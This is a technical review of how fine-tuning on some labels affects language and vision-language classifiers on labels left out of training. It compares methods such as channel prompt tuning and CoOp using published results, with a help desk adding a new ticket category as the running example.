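Statistical detectors try to tell whether a model was trained on a dataset without seeing its training data. One kind compares the model's word probabilities on the suspect dataset with those on similar text that it can't have read. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models and found that the detectors were right in only 201 of 335 cases. The comparison method raised false alarms when the two sets of text differed in style. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that clear records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence.

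A detector can also find nothing because the test set is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of items needed to catch contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α e))²

Here α is the share of items that the model was trained on, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores on those items and on the rest, in standard deviations. If α is 0.1 and e is 0.5, the test needs about 2,500 items. If α is 0.05 and e is unchanged, it needs about 9,900. Few labels have that many test examples. The formula is also unreliable for small samples, where Shihab and colleagues got better estimates by simulating the actual test.

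The company's simplest option is to test on its own recent tickets. They have never been public, so no model should have read them unless the company sent them to a provider that trains on customer data.

### What to report

An invented result for the held-out login label, with four candidates, shows why one number isn't enough:

| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seen labels, after training without login | 88% |
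| Login, after training without login | 52% |
| Login, before any training on tickets | 60% |
| Login, after training on all four labels | 85% |
| Login, by random guessing | 25% |
| Login, after training without login, worst wording | 31% |

The model scored 60% on login before the company trained it and 52% afterwards, so training on the other labels made it worse at login. The drop shows up only when the untrained score is included, because 52% is still better than random guessing.

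The fully trained model's score shows how much a model trained without the label could improve. In Fabozzi and colleagues' study, a 24-billion-parameter model's agreement with human ratings of fear, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 58.0 before training to 80.5 after training on all eight emotions. A model trained without fear could therefore be expected to gain at most about 22 points. If even the fully trained model does badly, the label may be vague or the annotators may have disagreed about it.

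A report should state the number of candidate labels, because the chance level depends on it. When the labels were unexplained letter codes, Beskorovainyi's older release scored 0.265 with five candidates, where random guessing would have given 0.20, and 0.104 with 18, where it would have given 0.056.

The wording of the labels can affect the score as much as the choice of model. With five candidate labels, the same release scored 0.957 on the same questions when the labels used the English names from its training data, and 0.633 when they used jargon. A company that uses internal codes or abbreviations for its ticket categories should include them in the test. Trying more wordings can lower the worst score but never raise it, so a report should list the wordings tried along with the result.

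## What happens when a small language model is trained with one label missing

It makes sense to train a language model on the company's old tickets because they show how its customers write, even though none is about privacy. Min and colleagues tested how such training affects a model's use of a label missing from the examples. They trained the same small model in five ways on a handful of examples, leaving out one label each time, and then tested it with every label as a candidate.

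### Five ways to train the same model

The model was GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million parameters and represents a text as a vector h of 1,280 numbers. The training methods differ mainly in which parameters they change.

| Method | What training changes | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the model | about 770 million |
| Head tuning | The rows of the output matrix O for the tokens in the label phrases | 6,400 |
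| Transformation tuning | A new matrix U between h and O | 1,638,400 |
| Direct prompt tuning | 20 vectors in front of the text | 25,600 |
| Channel prompt tuning | 20 vectors in front of the label's words | 25,600 |

The count for head tuning covers the five different tokens in "It was great." and "It was terrible.", including the full stop. Transformation tuning replaces softmax(Oh) with softmax(OUh) and leaves O frozen. U starts as the identity matrix, which doesn't change h, so the model begins with its original predictions.

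Direct and channel prompt tuning make the cleanest comparison because they train the same number of vectors and freeze the entire model. Only the order of text and label differs. If u stands for the 20 vectors, x for the text and v(c) for the words of label c, the scores are

direct: P(v(c) | u, x)

channel: P(x | u, v(c))

Each training set had only 16 examples in total, drawn at random from the remaining labels. Min and colleagues used four wordings of the labels and five samples of training data, which gave 20 runs for each method and dataset. Training lasted 100 steps with all 16 examples in one batch, so the model processed each example about 100 times. There was no validation set for deciding whether to stop a run early.

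Four of the six datasets have two labels: SST-2 and MR (film reviews), CR (electronics reviews), and Subj (subjective and objective sentences). SST-5 has five ratings for film reviews, and TREC has six answer types.

### Accuracy with one label missing

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is the same model without any training, scored with the empty-input correction.

| Dataset | Full | Head | Transformation | Direct prompt | Channel prompt | Untrained direct, corrected |
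|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 85.5 | 80.3 |
| MR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| CR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| Subj | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.6 | 52.0 |
| SST-5 | 40.1 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| TREC | 50.8 | 44.8 | 44.6 | 33.9 | 34.3 | 27.7 |

On the two-label datasets, every trained direct model did no better than guessing. On SST-2, the models had almost certainly learned to give the same answer to every review. The standard SST-2 development set, a common choice for testing, has 444 positive and 428 negative sentences, so always answering "positive" scores 50.9% and always answering "negative" scores 49.1%. The worst run of every direct method scored 49.1%, and the average of 50.2% fits three training samples with only positive reviews and two with only negative ones.

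Direct prompt tuning failed in the same way as head tuning, which is the most important result for anyone who expects a prompt to protect a new label. The missing label had a sensible phrase, and its rows in O were frozen. Training changed only the new vectors, which contain about 0.003% as many numbers as the model, but this was enough to make the model ignore the review. As the gradient argument predicts, freezing the label's rows did not protect it, because the new vectors could still change h.

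Direct training compares even less favourably with the untrained model, which reached 80.3% using the corrected direct score. Training on the 16 positive reviews lowered this to 50.2%.

Channel prompt tuning on examples of only one label reached 85.5%, up from 77.1% for untrained channel scoring. This is probably because the 20 vectors come before every label's words, so anything they encode about film reviews applies to both labels. Suppose a negative review has a log-probability of −60 after "It was great" and −58 after "It was terrible". If training on positive reviews raises these to −52 and −50, the model predicts reviews better and still picks the right label.

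But sharing vectors between labels doesn't guarantee this result. In *LASP*, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2022) describe large drops in accuracy on unseen classes when researchers train prompt vectors for CLIP and similar models, which also take the class name as input. They added a loss term that kept the learned prompts close to hand-written ones. They could also include the names of classes that had no images in training. For new classes, the method matched or beat CLIP with hand-written prompts on eight of 11 datasets.

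The two-label tests are unusually hard on direct training because, when only one label remains, a model can minimize its loss by always giving that label. The company has three seen labels, so its classifier would still have to use the ticket's content to tell billing from delivery. The two-label results show that direct training can stop a model from ever choosing a new label, but they probably exaggerate how quickly this would happen at the help desk.

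One row of the table may also contain an error. MR and CR have identical channel results, with an average of 80.9% and a worst run of 74.8%. A copying mistake seems more likely than a coincidence. The main finding doesn't depend on either row.

### How often the missing label was right

Min and colleagues report accuracy over the whole test set and give no separate figure for the missing label. On the two-label datasets, the overall score still sets a minimum. If half the test texts have the missing label, overall accuracy A is the average of seen accuracy S and unseen accuracy U:

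A = (S + U) / 2

S cannot exceed 100%, so U must be at least 2A − 100. Channel prompt tuning therefore correctly classified at least 71% of the texts with the missing label on SST-2, and at least 62% on MR. On Subj the minimum is only 33%, so it might have misclassified most of the sentences with the missing label.

SST-5 and TREC have no such minimum, and a model can score well on them by predicting only the seen labels. On TREC, full fine-tuning scored 50.8%, head tuning 44.8% and channel prompt tuning 34.3%. Min and colleagues state that none of the direct models could predict the missing label, and they attribute head tuning's lead to its strong results on the other labels.

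The size of head tuning's loss supports this explanation. Head tuning scored 54.1% on TREC when training could include all six labels. If it lost one label completely and kept its accuracy on the other five, the expected score would be about 54.1 × 5/6 = 45.1%, close to the actual 44.8%. The loss in a single run would depend heavily on which label was missing, because 138 of the 500 questions in the standard test set need a description and only nine ask about an abbreviation.

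On TREC, the uncorrected direct score without training was 38.7%, higher than the score after either kind of prompt tuning. Even the channel model therefore has no advantage over no training if the comparison includes that score. Min and colleagues suggest that sorting questions by answer type is too unlike ordinary language modelling for a frozen model to do well.

### How much accuracy each method keeps

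The share of accuracy that a method keeps is its score with one label missing divided by its score after ordinary training. The table leaves out CR because of the suspicious duplicate.

| Dataset | Channel prompt, ordinary training | Channel prompt, one missing | Share kept | Head, ordinary training | Head, one missing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 99.7% | 80.2 | 50.2 | 62.6% |
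| MR | 81.7 | 80.9 | 99.0% | 73.7 | 50.0 | 67.8% |
| Subj | 75.5 | 66.6 | 88.2% | 86.3 | 50.0 | 57.9% |
| SST-5 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 103.3% | 34.9 | 34.3 | 98.3% |
| TREC | 37.1 | 34.3 | 92.5% | 54.1 | 44.8 | 82.8% |

Channel prompt tuning performed almost as well on the film reviews when one label was missing from training. Its apparent gain on SST-5 is probably noise, since the results for ordinary training are averaged over 80 runs and those with a missing label over only 20.

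These shares understate the losses, because guessing between two labels already gives 50% accuracy. Head tuning kept 58% of its accuracy on Subj but did no better than chance. Channel prompt tuning kept 99% of its margin over chance on SST-2 and 65% on Subj, while head tuning kept less than 1% on SST-2 and nothing on Subj.

With more labels, this ratio has the same weakness as overall accuracy. On TREC, direct prompt tuning couldn't predict the missing label, yet it kept 94.4% of its score from ordinary training, slightly more than channel prompt tuning did, because that score was only 35.9%.

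The table also shows that head tuning was 10.8 points more accurate than channel prompt tuning on Subj when both labels were in the training data. Head tuning is the better choice for a task like that if the label set will never change.

### Labels that are missing by chance or merely rare

Some labels were missing even from the ordinary training sets. Each set had 16 randomly drawn examples, while Yahoo has ten topics and DBPedia has 14. If K labels are equally common, the probability that a particular label is absent from all 16 examples is

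(1 − 1/K)^16

This is 0.185 for Yahoo and 0.306 for DBPedia, so on average about two of Yahoo's topics and four of DBPedia's had no training examples.

Min and colleagues point out that channel prompt tuning outperformed head tuning by the most on these datasets, and they suggest that missing labels are the reason.

| Dataset | Full | Head | Direct prompt | Channel prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (10 topics) | 48.9 | 39.1 | 27.4 | 54.0 |
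| DBPedia (14 topics) | 66.3 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 67.7 |

These results are closer to the company's situation than the two-label tests, because many labels remain in training. They suggest that full fine-tuning may not always stop a model from predicting an absent label. With four of 14 topics missing, a model that never predicted them could score at most about 70% on DBPedia. Fully fine-tuned models averaged 66.3%, so they must have been nearly perfect on the other topics or sometimes right about an absent one. Near-perfect accuracy seems unlikely with only one or two examples for most topics, but the published averages can't confirm which explanation is correct.

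Min and colleagues also varied the share of negative reviews from zero to half in SST-2 and MR training sets of 16 and 64 examples. All the direct methods were sensitive to the imbalance, while channel prompt tuning was largely unaffected. With 16 examples, it beat even full fine-tuning when fewer than four were negative. When the labels were nearly balanced, head tuning matched or beat channel prompt tuning.

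Repeating the rare examples until both labels were equally common helped the direct models. Direct prompt tuning then matched or beat full fine-tuning and head tuning when negative reviews were scarce. The company could do the same once its first few privacy tickets arrive, but repetition can't help before then.

### A correction that nobody applied to the trained models

The empty-input correction might have improved the trained direct models. Min and colleagues used it only when the model's weights stayed fixed, so we don't know how much of the drop in performance it would have reversed.

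The experiments with examples in the prompt give some reason for optimism, because much of the bias toward the labels in the prompt seems to have been easy to measure and remove. In one version, the model processed each of the 16 examples in a separate prompt, and the program multiplied the resulting probabilities. The correction raised accuracy from 16.6% to 50.6% on Yahoo and from 46.8% to 72.6% on DBPedia. The corrected DBPedia result is about five points higher than channel prompt tuning achieved, although several topics would usually have had no example among the 16.

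The same could be true after training. If training raises the logit of "great" by the same amount for every review and for an empty input, dividing by the empty-input probability cancels the change exactly. Mai and colleagues found a similar uniform shift in image classifiers. But if training on one label has made the model insensitive to the review, the correction won't help. It takes little computation, so the company should try it before abandoning a trained direct classifier.

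### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Min and colleagues also trained the model on one dataset and tested it on a different one. When all the test labels are new, this can't show whether trained labels suppress a new one, because no trained label is among the options.

Channel prompt tuning beat every direct method, including full fine-tuning, on all the test datasets except TREC. It transferred best between similar tasks. For example, after training on two-way sentiment, it was nearly as accurate on five-way sentiment as a model trained on that task. Between unrelated tasks, it did little better than with no training. Head tuning couldn't be used when the training and test datasets had different labels, because it trains only the rows for the labels in its training data.

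*MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with far more training tasks, trained GPT-2 Large on dozens of datasets at once and tested it on tasks outside that collection. The table shows average macro-F1 on 20 new classification tasks. Some models also had 16 examples of the new task in the prompt.

| Scoring and prompt | No extra training | Trained on 43 other classification tasks | Trained on 37 tasks of other kinds |
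|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 34.2 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| Channel, no examples | 37.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Direct, 16 examples | 37.4 | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Channel, 16 examples | 46.3 | 50.7 | 50.6 |

Direct training helped on average here, a much better result than in the missing-label test. Varied training may teach a model to follow whatever labels it is given instead of favouring a fixed set. But the improvement was not reliable. On new tasks from subject areas absent from training, such as finance or climate, the direct score without examples fell from 32.6 to 28.0 after training on the classification tasks, while the channel score rose from 29.1 to 31.1.

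In *MetaICL*, channel scoring also outperformed direct scoring only on classification. When the model was trained and tested on question answering without examples, direct scoring reached 45.7% and channel scoring 42.1%.

### More examples and larger models

Once there are 64 training examples, channel prompt tuning no longer outperforms head tuning, and with full training sets it also falls behind direct prompt tuning. Min and colleagues offer two reasons why channel models do better with little data. A channel model has to predict every word of the text, so it may learn more from each example when there are few of them. Small random samples are also more likely to have uneven numbers of examples per label, which harms direct models more.

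This is a problem for the company, which has several thousand tickets. With that much data, channel prompt tuning would probably be less accurate on billing, delivery and login. It is also unclear whether it would still work for the privacy label, because Min and colleagues ran the missing-label test with only 16 examples. Longer training could make the 20 vectors work well only with the words of the labels seen in training.

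The model's size is another limit, because no one seems to have published a repeat of the missing-label test on a larger model. Min and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.6 billion parameters, and the ranking of the methods stayed fairly similar, but they did not deliberately exclude a label from training in that comparison. The published code, *Channel LM Prompting* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), has instructions for training and for transfer between datasets but no command for the missing-label test, so anyone repeating it would have to write that part again.

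Later work addresses parts of this question. Kumar and colleagues used channel scoring with six families of open models, but did not train them. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested direct models with up to 56 billion parameters on some of the same datasets, with four examples in each prompt. Without training, GPT-2 Large scored 35.5% on TREC and 49.1% on Subj, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 58.4% and 87.5%. GPT-2's difficulty with these tasks is therefore partly due to its size.

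Larger models could still become worse at other tasks after direct training. Cho and colleagues compared accuracy on the dataset used for training with accuracy on the other datasets:

| Model | Before training | Trained dataset, after | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 66.0 | 78.3 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 15 billion | 72.6 | 78.3 | 63.6 |
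| Qwen2.5, 33 billion | 75.3 | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3, 56 billion | 71.0 | 82.8 | 64.9 |

The losses on other datasets ranged from 4 to 13 points, even though the prompts contained examples of the new task. Cho and colleagues also describe how models favor the labels in a prompt's examples when the correct label is not among them.

Narrow training can cause similar trouble with instructions. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that Qwen3 models trained on one classification task sometimes ignored a new question about similar texts, even though they had answered it correctly before that training. Later instruction training largely fixed this.

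Other results are more favourable. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on several hate-speech datasets with written instructions. On a task from AMI18, a misogyny dataset, the model scored 59.8 before this training, 78.4 after training on the other datasets and 81.0 after training on all of them. Training without AMI18 therefore achieved 88% of the gain. The other datasets may have included similar labels, so this is better evidence that the model can handle new data than that it can handle new categories. Fabozzi and colleagues also found gains on emotions left out of training, more consistently with 24 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

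Describing the new label in the prompt may make the biggest difference, and GPT-2 had no such description in the missing-label test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested a fine-tuned classifier of exam-style questions on an invented subject, magic. The classifier's accuracy on the broad category was zero without a description of the new subject and 94.1% with one. But all 102 test questions were about magic, so a classifier that assigned everything to the new subject would have scored 100%. The company's equivalent test would also have to include old billing tickets, to check that the new description doesn't cause the classifier to label them as privacy.

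## How much larger models keep after training on some labels

Min and colleagues ran their missing-label test on a model with about 770 million parameters. The closest tests of larger language models left out one emotion at a time. A 24-billion-parameter model kept most of the benefit of training in one test, but a 1-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than before training in the other. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers for longer and have found ways to train on some classes without losing accuracy on the rest.

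### Leaving out one emotion

Fabozzi and colleagues used 1,177 short conversational phrases that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers filtered by hand. Two people rated each phrase from 0 to 100 for anger, anxiety, fear, sadness, disgust, optimism, excitement and surprise. They also rated how positive and how agitated it was. The researchers trained two Mistral models on 706 phrases, used 176 for validation and tested on the other 295. Each model received a phrase and a list of emotions, and returned a rating for each emotion in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Training used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

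The measure of success was the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which compares the model's ratings x with the human ratings y:

CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, σ is a standard deviation and μ is an average. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no agreement gives 0. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure is lower when a model ranks the phrases correctly but rates them all too high. If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation is perfect, a constant error of 20 points lowers the coefficient to 800/1,200, or 0.67.

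The table shows results averaged over the eight emotions, with the coefficient multiplied by 100. The last column is the gain from training without the emotion divided by the gain from training with it.

| Model | Untrained | Trained without the emotion | Trained with all eight | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 53.3 | 77.8 | 41% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.9 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 72% |

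Both models improved on every emotion they had not trained on. The smaller one gained more points but still scored well below the untrained larger one. For an emotion without examples, switching to the larger model therefore helped more than training the smaller one.

The 24B model did almost as well on anxiety without training on it (85.3) as with it (87.1). It might have learned about anxiety from the ratings of fear, but learning about fear from the ratings of anxiety worked less well. Fear scored 70.6 without training and 80.5 with it. The raters may have used "fear" more narrowly. They gave it a zero for 206 of the test phrases, compared with 119 for anxiety, and a model can't learn that boundary from the word alone. Similarly, the name "privacy" doesn't make clear whether a complaint about marketing emails belongs there.

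Part of the gain on the missing emotion may come from learning how these two people use the scale, for instance how often they give a zero, which should improve the model's predictions for every emotion. A ticket classifier has no such scale to learn, so its gain on a new category could be smaller.

The emotions were also rated separately. A phrase can score 80 for fear and 70 for anger, so training on anger doesn't require a low rating for fear. When a help desk puts each ticket in exactly one category, choosing one label rules out the others. The study can't show how much training on such labels would hurt a 24B model's performance on a new one.

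The 7B model also sometimes left out the emotion that was missing from its training, or rated emotions that were not in the request. This fits the gradient argument, because the emotion's name is part of the JSON output and training had rewarded only the other names. For optimism and excitement, Fabozzi and colleagues counted a missing rating as zero. That may have helped the model's score, since the human rating for optimism was zero on 191 of the 295 test phrases. A program could avoid these errors by writing the emotion's name itself and having the model generate only the number.

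The researchers also trained the models on the eight emotions alone, then asked for the two broader ratings, agitation and positivity. On agitation, the 24B model's score rose from 49.3 to 67.5, and the 7B model's rose from 40.1 to 62.1. When the training also included agitation, the models scored 73.5 and 76.6, respectively. On positivity, the 24B model's score rose from 91.3 to 95.2, while the 7B model's fell from 87.1 to 86.5.

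### A smaller model and 24 labels

Langner and colleagues ran a similar test with Gemma 3 1B on 10,000 Polish texts, including news, reviews, social media posts and textbook passages. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had labelled each text three times, and the majority answer became the label. The 24 labels included emotions such as "sad" and qualities such as "trustworthy" and "vulgar". The researchers removed one label from the training and validation data, tested the model on that label alone, and repeated this for all 24.

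They tried a single JSON answer covering the whole list and a separate yes/no question for each label. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common labels count for more than they do in macro-F1.

| Format and measure | Untrained | Trained without the label | Trained with all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, macro-F1 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.712 |
| JSON, micro-F1 | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.846 |
| Yes/no, macro-F1 | 0.363 | 0.286 | 0.722 |
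| Yes/no, micro-F1 | 0.445 | 0.178 | 0.866 |

Langner and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to reduce generalisation to unseen labels. The averages support this for yes/no questions but not for JSON, where scores rose slightly. The JSON model still kept only about 11% of the macro-F1 gain it got from training on all the labels. The best result on a missing label came from yes/no questions without fine-tuning.

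One might expect the opposite, because a yes/no question puts the label in the input, so training on other labels doesn't directly lower the probability of its name. But "yes" and "no" are still outputs, and training can make one of them the default. If most labels didn't apply to most training texts, the model may have learned to answer "no" to any unfamiliar question. That would hurt common labels most, which fits the steep fall in micro-F1. The published averages can't confirm this, because they don't separate missed labels from false alarms.

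The small rise for JSON may come from learning the format. Langner and colleagues attribute much of the untrained model's trouble with JSON to structured output errors, and the model would learn to produce valid answers from training on any 23 labels.

### Size, format or data?

Model size is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two studies, and the Mistral results support it. But the 7B Mistral model dates from 2023 and the 24B model from January 2025, so better pretraining could explain some of the larger model's advantage.

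Output format also matters, since Gemma's scores rose with one format and fell with the other. The data may matter just as much. The Mistral models trained on a few hundred short English phrases, while Gemma trained on longer Polish texts from a much larger collection. More training can move a model further from its original behaviour. Some of Gemma's labels were also hard to learn from a name. "Calm" scored only about 0.2 even after the model had trained on it.

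*Prompt the Unseen* provides a cleaner comparison of sizes, though its task is naming objects in pictures. The researchers connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model and trained only the layer between them, using 1,780 object labels. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions whose four options came either all from the training labels or all from a separate set.

| Language model | Trained labels | Unseen labels | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
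|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 74.9% | 59.4% | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 79.4% | 67.6% | 85% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84.2% | 74.2% | 88% | 83% |

The last column subtracts the 25% a model would score by guessing. Larger models kept more on both measures, although the largest comes from a different family. Freezing the language model probably helped all three, because training could not change what they had already learned about the unseen words. These were also fully unseen tests, so the models could not pick a trained label by mistake.

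### Learned prompts for images

CLIP computes the row for each class from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". A method called CoOp, short for Context Optimization, replaces the words before the class name with trained vectors. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, used four vectors, which together contain 2,048 numbers. If g is CLIP's text encoder and c_i stands for the name of class i, the row for that class is

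w_i = g(v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, c_i)

The four vectors start as the embeddings of the words "a photo of a". Training compares each image with the rows for all the classes in the training set, applies softmax and sends the gradient back through the text encoder to the four vectors. Both encoders stay frozen. All classes share the vectors, so a new class needs only a name to get a row, but training on the other classes affects that row.

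Zhou and colleagues split the classes of 11 datasets in half and tested each half separately. CLIP with hand-written prompts averaged 69.3% accuracy on the first half and 74.2% on the second. CoOp, trained on 16 images per class from the first half, raised accuracy on that half to 82.7% but lowered it on the second to 63.2%. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is about 71.7% for both methods, so training brought no overall benefit by that measure.

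The losses varied widely. On a texture dataset, accuracy on new classes fell from 59.9% to 41.2%, while on ImageNet it fell only from 68.1% to 67.9%. ImageNet's training half has 500 classes, many more than the training halves of the other datasets. That may have kept the vectors from becoming too specialised, although ImageNet could also be easier for CLIP in other ways.

CoOp's rows have become worse at separating the new classes, which is a different problem from the one Mai and colleagues found in image classifiers with a softmax head. In those classifiers, the new classes mostly kept their order, and adding a constant to their scores repaired much of the damage. In CoOp's case, the new classes are compared only with each other, so adding the same constant to all their scores would change nothing.

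CLIP has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because its developers had tuned the hand-written prompts using all the classes in the test data. CoOp's score also depends on how long it is trained. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization*, Zang, Goh and colleagues (2024) trained CoOp for 200 passes over the data and found that its accuracy on unknown classes dropped notably as it overfitted the known ones. Stopping early did not reliably solve this, because it was hard to find a point at which accuracy was high on both groups.

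### Adapting the prompt to each image

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a fixed prompt fits itself to the classes in the training set. Their remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small network that turns the image's vector into an adjustment π(x), which the program adds to each prompt vector:

v_m(x) = v_m + π(x)

The prompt therefore varies with the image, and training has to find adjustments that work for many images. Average accuracy was 80.5% on the trained classes and 71.7% on the new ones, with a harmonic mean of 75.8%. The improvement doesn't seem to come from more trainable parameters. On ImageNet, a version of CoOp with 60 prompt vectors scored 65.3% on new classes, while CoCoOp, with a similar number of trainable parameters, scored 70.4%.

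CoCoOp still trailed CLIP on new classes in seven of the 11 datasets. It is also slow because the text encoder must recompute every class's row for each image. CLIP and CoOp can compute the rows once and store them.

The researchers also tested the methods with all the classes as candidates, which is closer to the help desk's situation. CLIP scored 65.2%, CoOp 65.6% and CoCoOp 69.1%. CoOp's training images improved accuracy over CLIP by less than half a percentage point.

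### Keeping the relations between class names

Jung and Lee (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge*, looked at what happens to the rows for new classes. For each class i, they turned its similarities to the other classes into a probability distribution:

P_ij = exp(cos(g_i, g_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(g_i, g_k)/τ)

A high P_ij means that class i's vector is much closer to class j's than to those of the other classes. On a set of satellite images, the hand-written prompts produced sensible relations between classes. After CoOp's training, "river" was closer to "forest" than to "sea or lake", and "sea or lake" was unusually close to "highway or road". The classifier's scores for images of rivers and images of seas or lakes also overlapped heavily.

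Their remedy, SAR, is meant to preserve these relations. ChatGPT generates 200 more class names related to those in the training set. During training, a penalty then limits how much the learned prompt changes the similarity distributions among all these names. The extra classes need no images. Adding SAR to CoOp raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 73.8% on new classes and from 82.4% to 82.8% on the trained classes. (CoOp started higher here than in the CoCoOp experiments, perhaps because Jung and Lee trained it for fewer passes.) SAR also raised new-class accuracy for four stronger methods, but only by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

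Some of ChatGPT's suggestions may have matched the hidden classes. A request for more types of land cover could easily produce "river", for example. This makes the test less strict, but it doesn't make the method less useful. A company could also list topics that its customers might raise in future and check that training preserves the relations between them.

Zang and colleagues went further and created training examples from class names. Their method predicts image vectors for an unknown class by combining those of similar known classes, so it might combine cat and bear vectors to predict raccoon vectors. It then trains on the real and predicted vectors together. This gives the new class some positive examples, which a penalty on its row cannot do, but the quality of those examples depends on how accurate the predictions are.

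### Current results for image classifiers

The table gives averages over the same 11 datasets for methods built on CLIP. The first three rows come from Zhou and colleagues. The results for KgCoOp and PromptSRC come from *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), those for CLIP-LoRA from *MMLoP* (2026), and those for LLaMP from *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026).

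| Method | What training changes | Trained classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | One shared prompt | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp | A prompt adjusted for each image | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| KgCoOp | A shared prompt held close to the hand-written one | 80.7 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| CLIP-LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | 85.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
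| PromptSRC | Prompts for text and image, held close to CLIP's behaviour | 84.2 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| LLaMP | Prompts that draw on a language model | 85.2 | 77.7 | 81.3 |

The newest methods no longer reduce accuracy on new classes, but they still mostly benefit the classes in the training set. LLaMP gained about 16 points on trained classes and 3.5 on new ones. Methods that don't tune prompts can also lose accuracy on new classes. CLIP-LoRA has the highest accuracy on trained classes in the table but still falls below CLIP on new ones. *ProCAP* (2026) also reports a harmonic mean of 81.3, so progress on this benchmark has slowed.

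*Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to using one prompt for two goals. One part of the loss rewards accuracy on the trained classes, while the other keeps the prompt close to CLIP's original behaviour. In all eight cases measured, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions at the end of training. That alone is weak evidence, because training stops when the two gradients balance, which they can do only by opposing each other.

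In their experiments, none of seven single-prompt designs clearly did better than changing the weight of the second part. The researchers then trained one prompt for each goal and combined the resulting class vectors, with 20% of the weight on the specialised prompt. Compared with an earlier method that also continues training from a finished prompt, this raised the average harmonic mean by 0.78 points when they started from CoOp and by 0.33 when they started from KgCoOp. The gains are small, but using the combined vectors takes no extra computation.

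A better pretrained model can also make a large difference. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) tested PE-Core, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, without training it on the 11 datasets. With all the classes as candidates, PE-Core averaged 79.7% and a larger version reached 83.8%, compared with 65.3% for CLIP. CoCoOp's training added only about four points to CLIP's score in the same kind of test.

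Bensaid and colleagues also give a simple account of how much a class name is worth. Suppose that the images of a class scatter around an unknown centre with variance σ², and that the vector for its name misses the centre with variance τ². With n labelled images whose average vector is x̄, and a name vector t, the best estimate of the centre is

m = (n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The name therefore counts as κ extra images. For models like CLIP, the researchers put κ between 4 and 8. If κ is 4, the name and four images have equal weight. With no images, the estimate is just the name's vector. In this model, images of other classes do not enter the formula, so training on them does not change the new class's row. With a shared prompt, training on other classes can change that row.

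### Keeping a text model attentive to its labels

A text model trained on one set of categories can learn the categories and stop using the list in its prompt. If "billing", "delivery" and "login" keep the same meanings throughout training, reading their definitions does not reduce the loss further. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025), in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, tried to prevent this by shuffling the definitions during training. In one batch, "neutral" might mean any hint of approval, and in the next any hint of criticism, so the model can find the right answer only by reading the definitions in the prompt.

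They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with replacing the label names by fixed codes such as "alpha" and "beta". The model, SALMONN, has 13 billion parameters and accepts both speech and text. One task was to classify speech as positive, negative or neutral, and another was to recognise 18 kinds of action in bank calls, such as asking a question. They used a third task, finding names of people, places and similar things, only for testing. The table gives F1 scores on tasks that were absent from training.

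| Training task → test task | Examples in prompt | Untrained | Ordinary | Codes | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment → bank calls | 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Sentiment → bank calls | 5 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 22.6 | 47.0 |
| Bank calls → sentiment | 0 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
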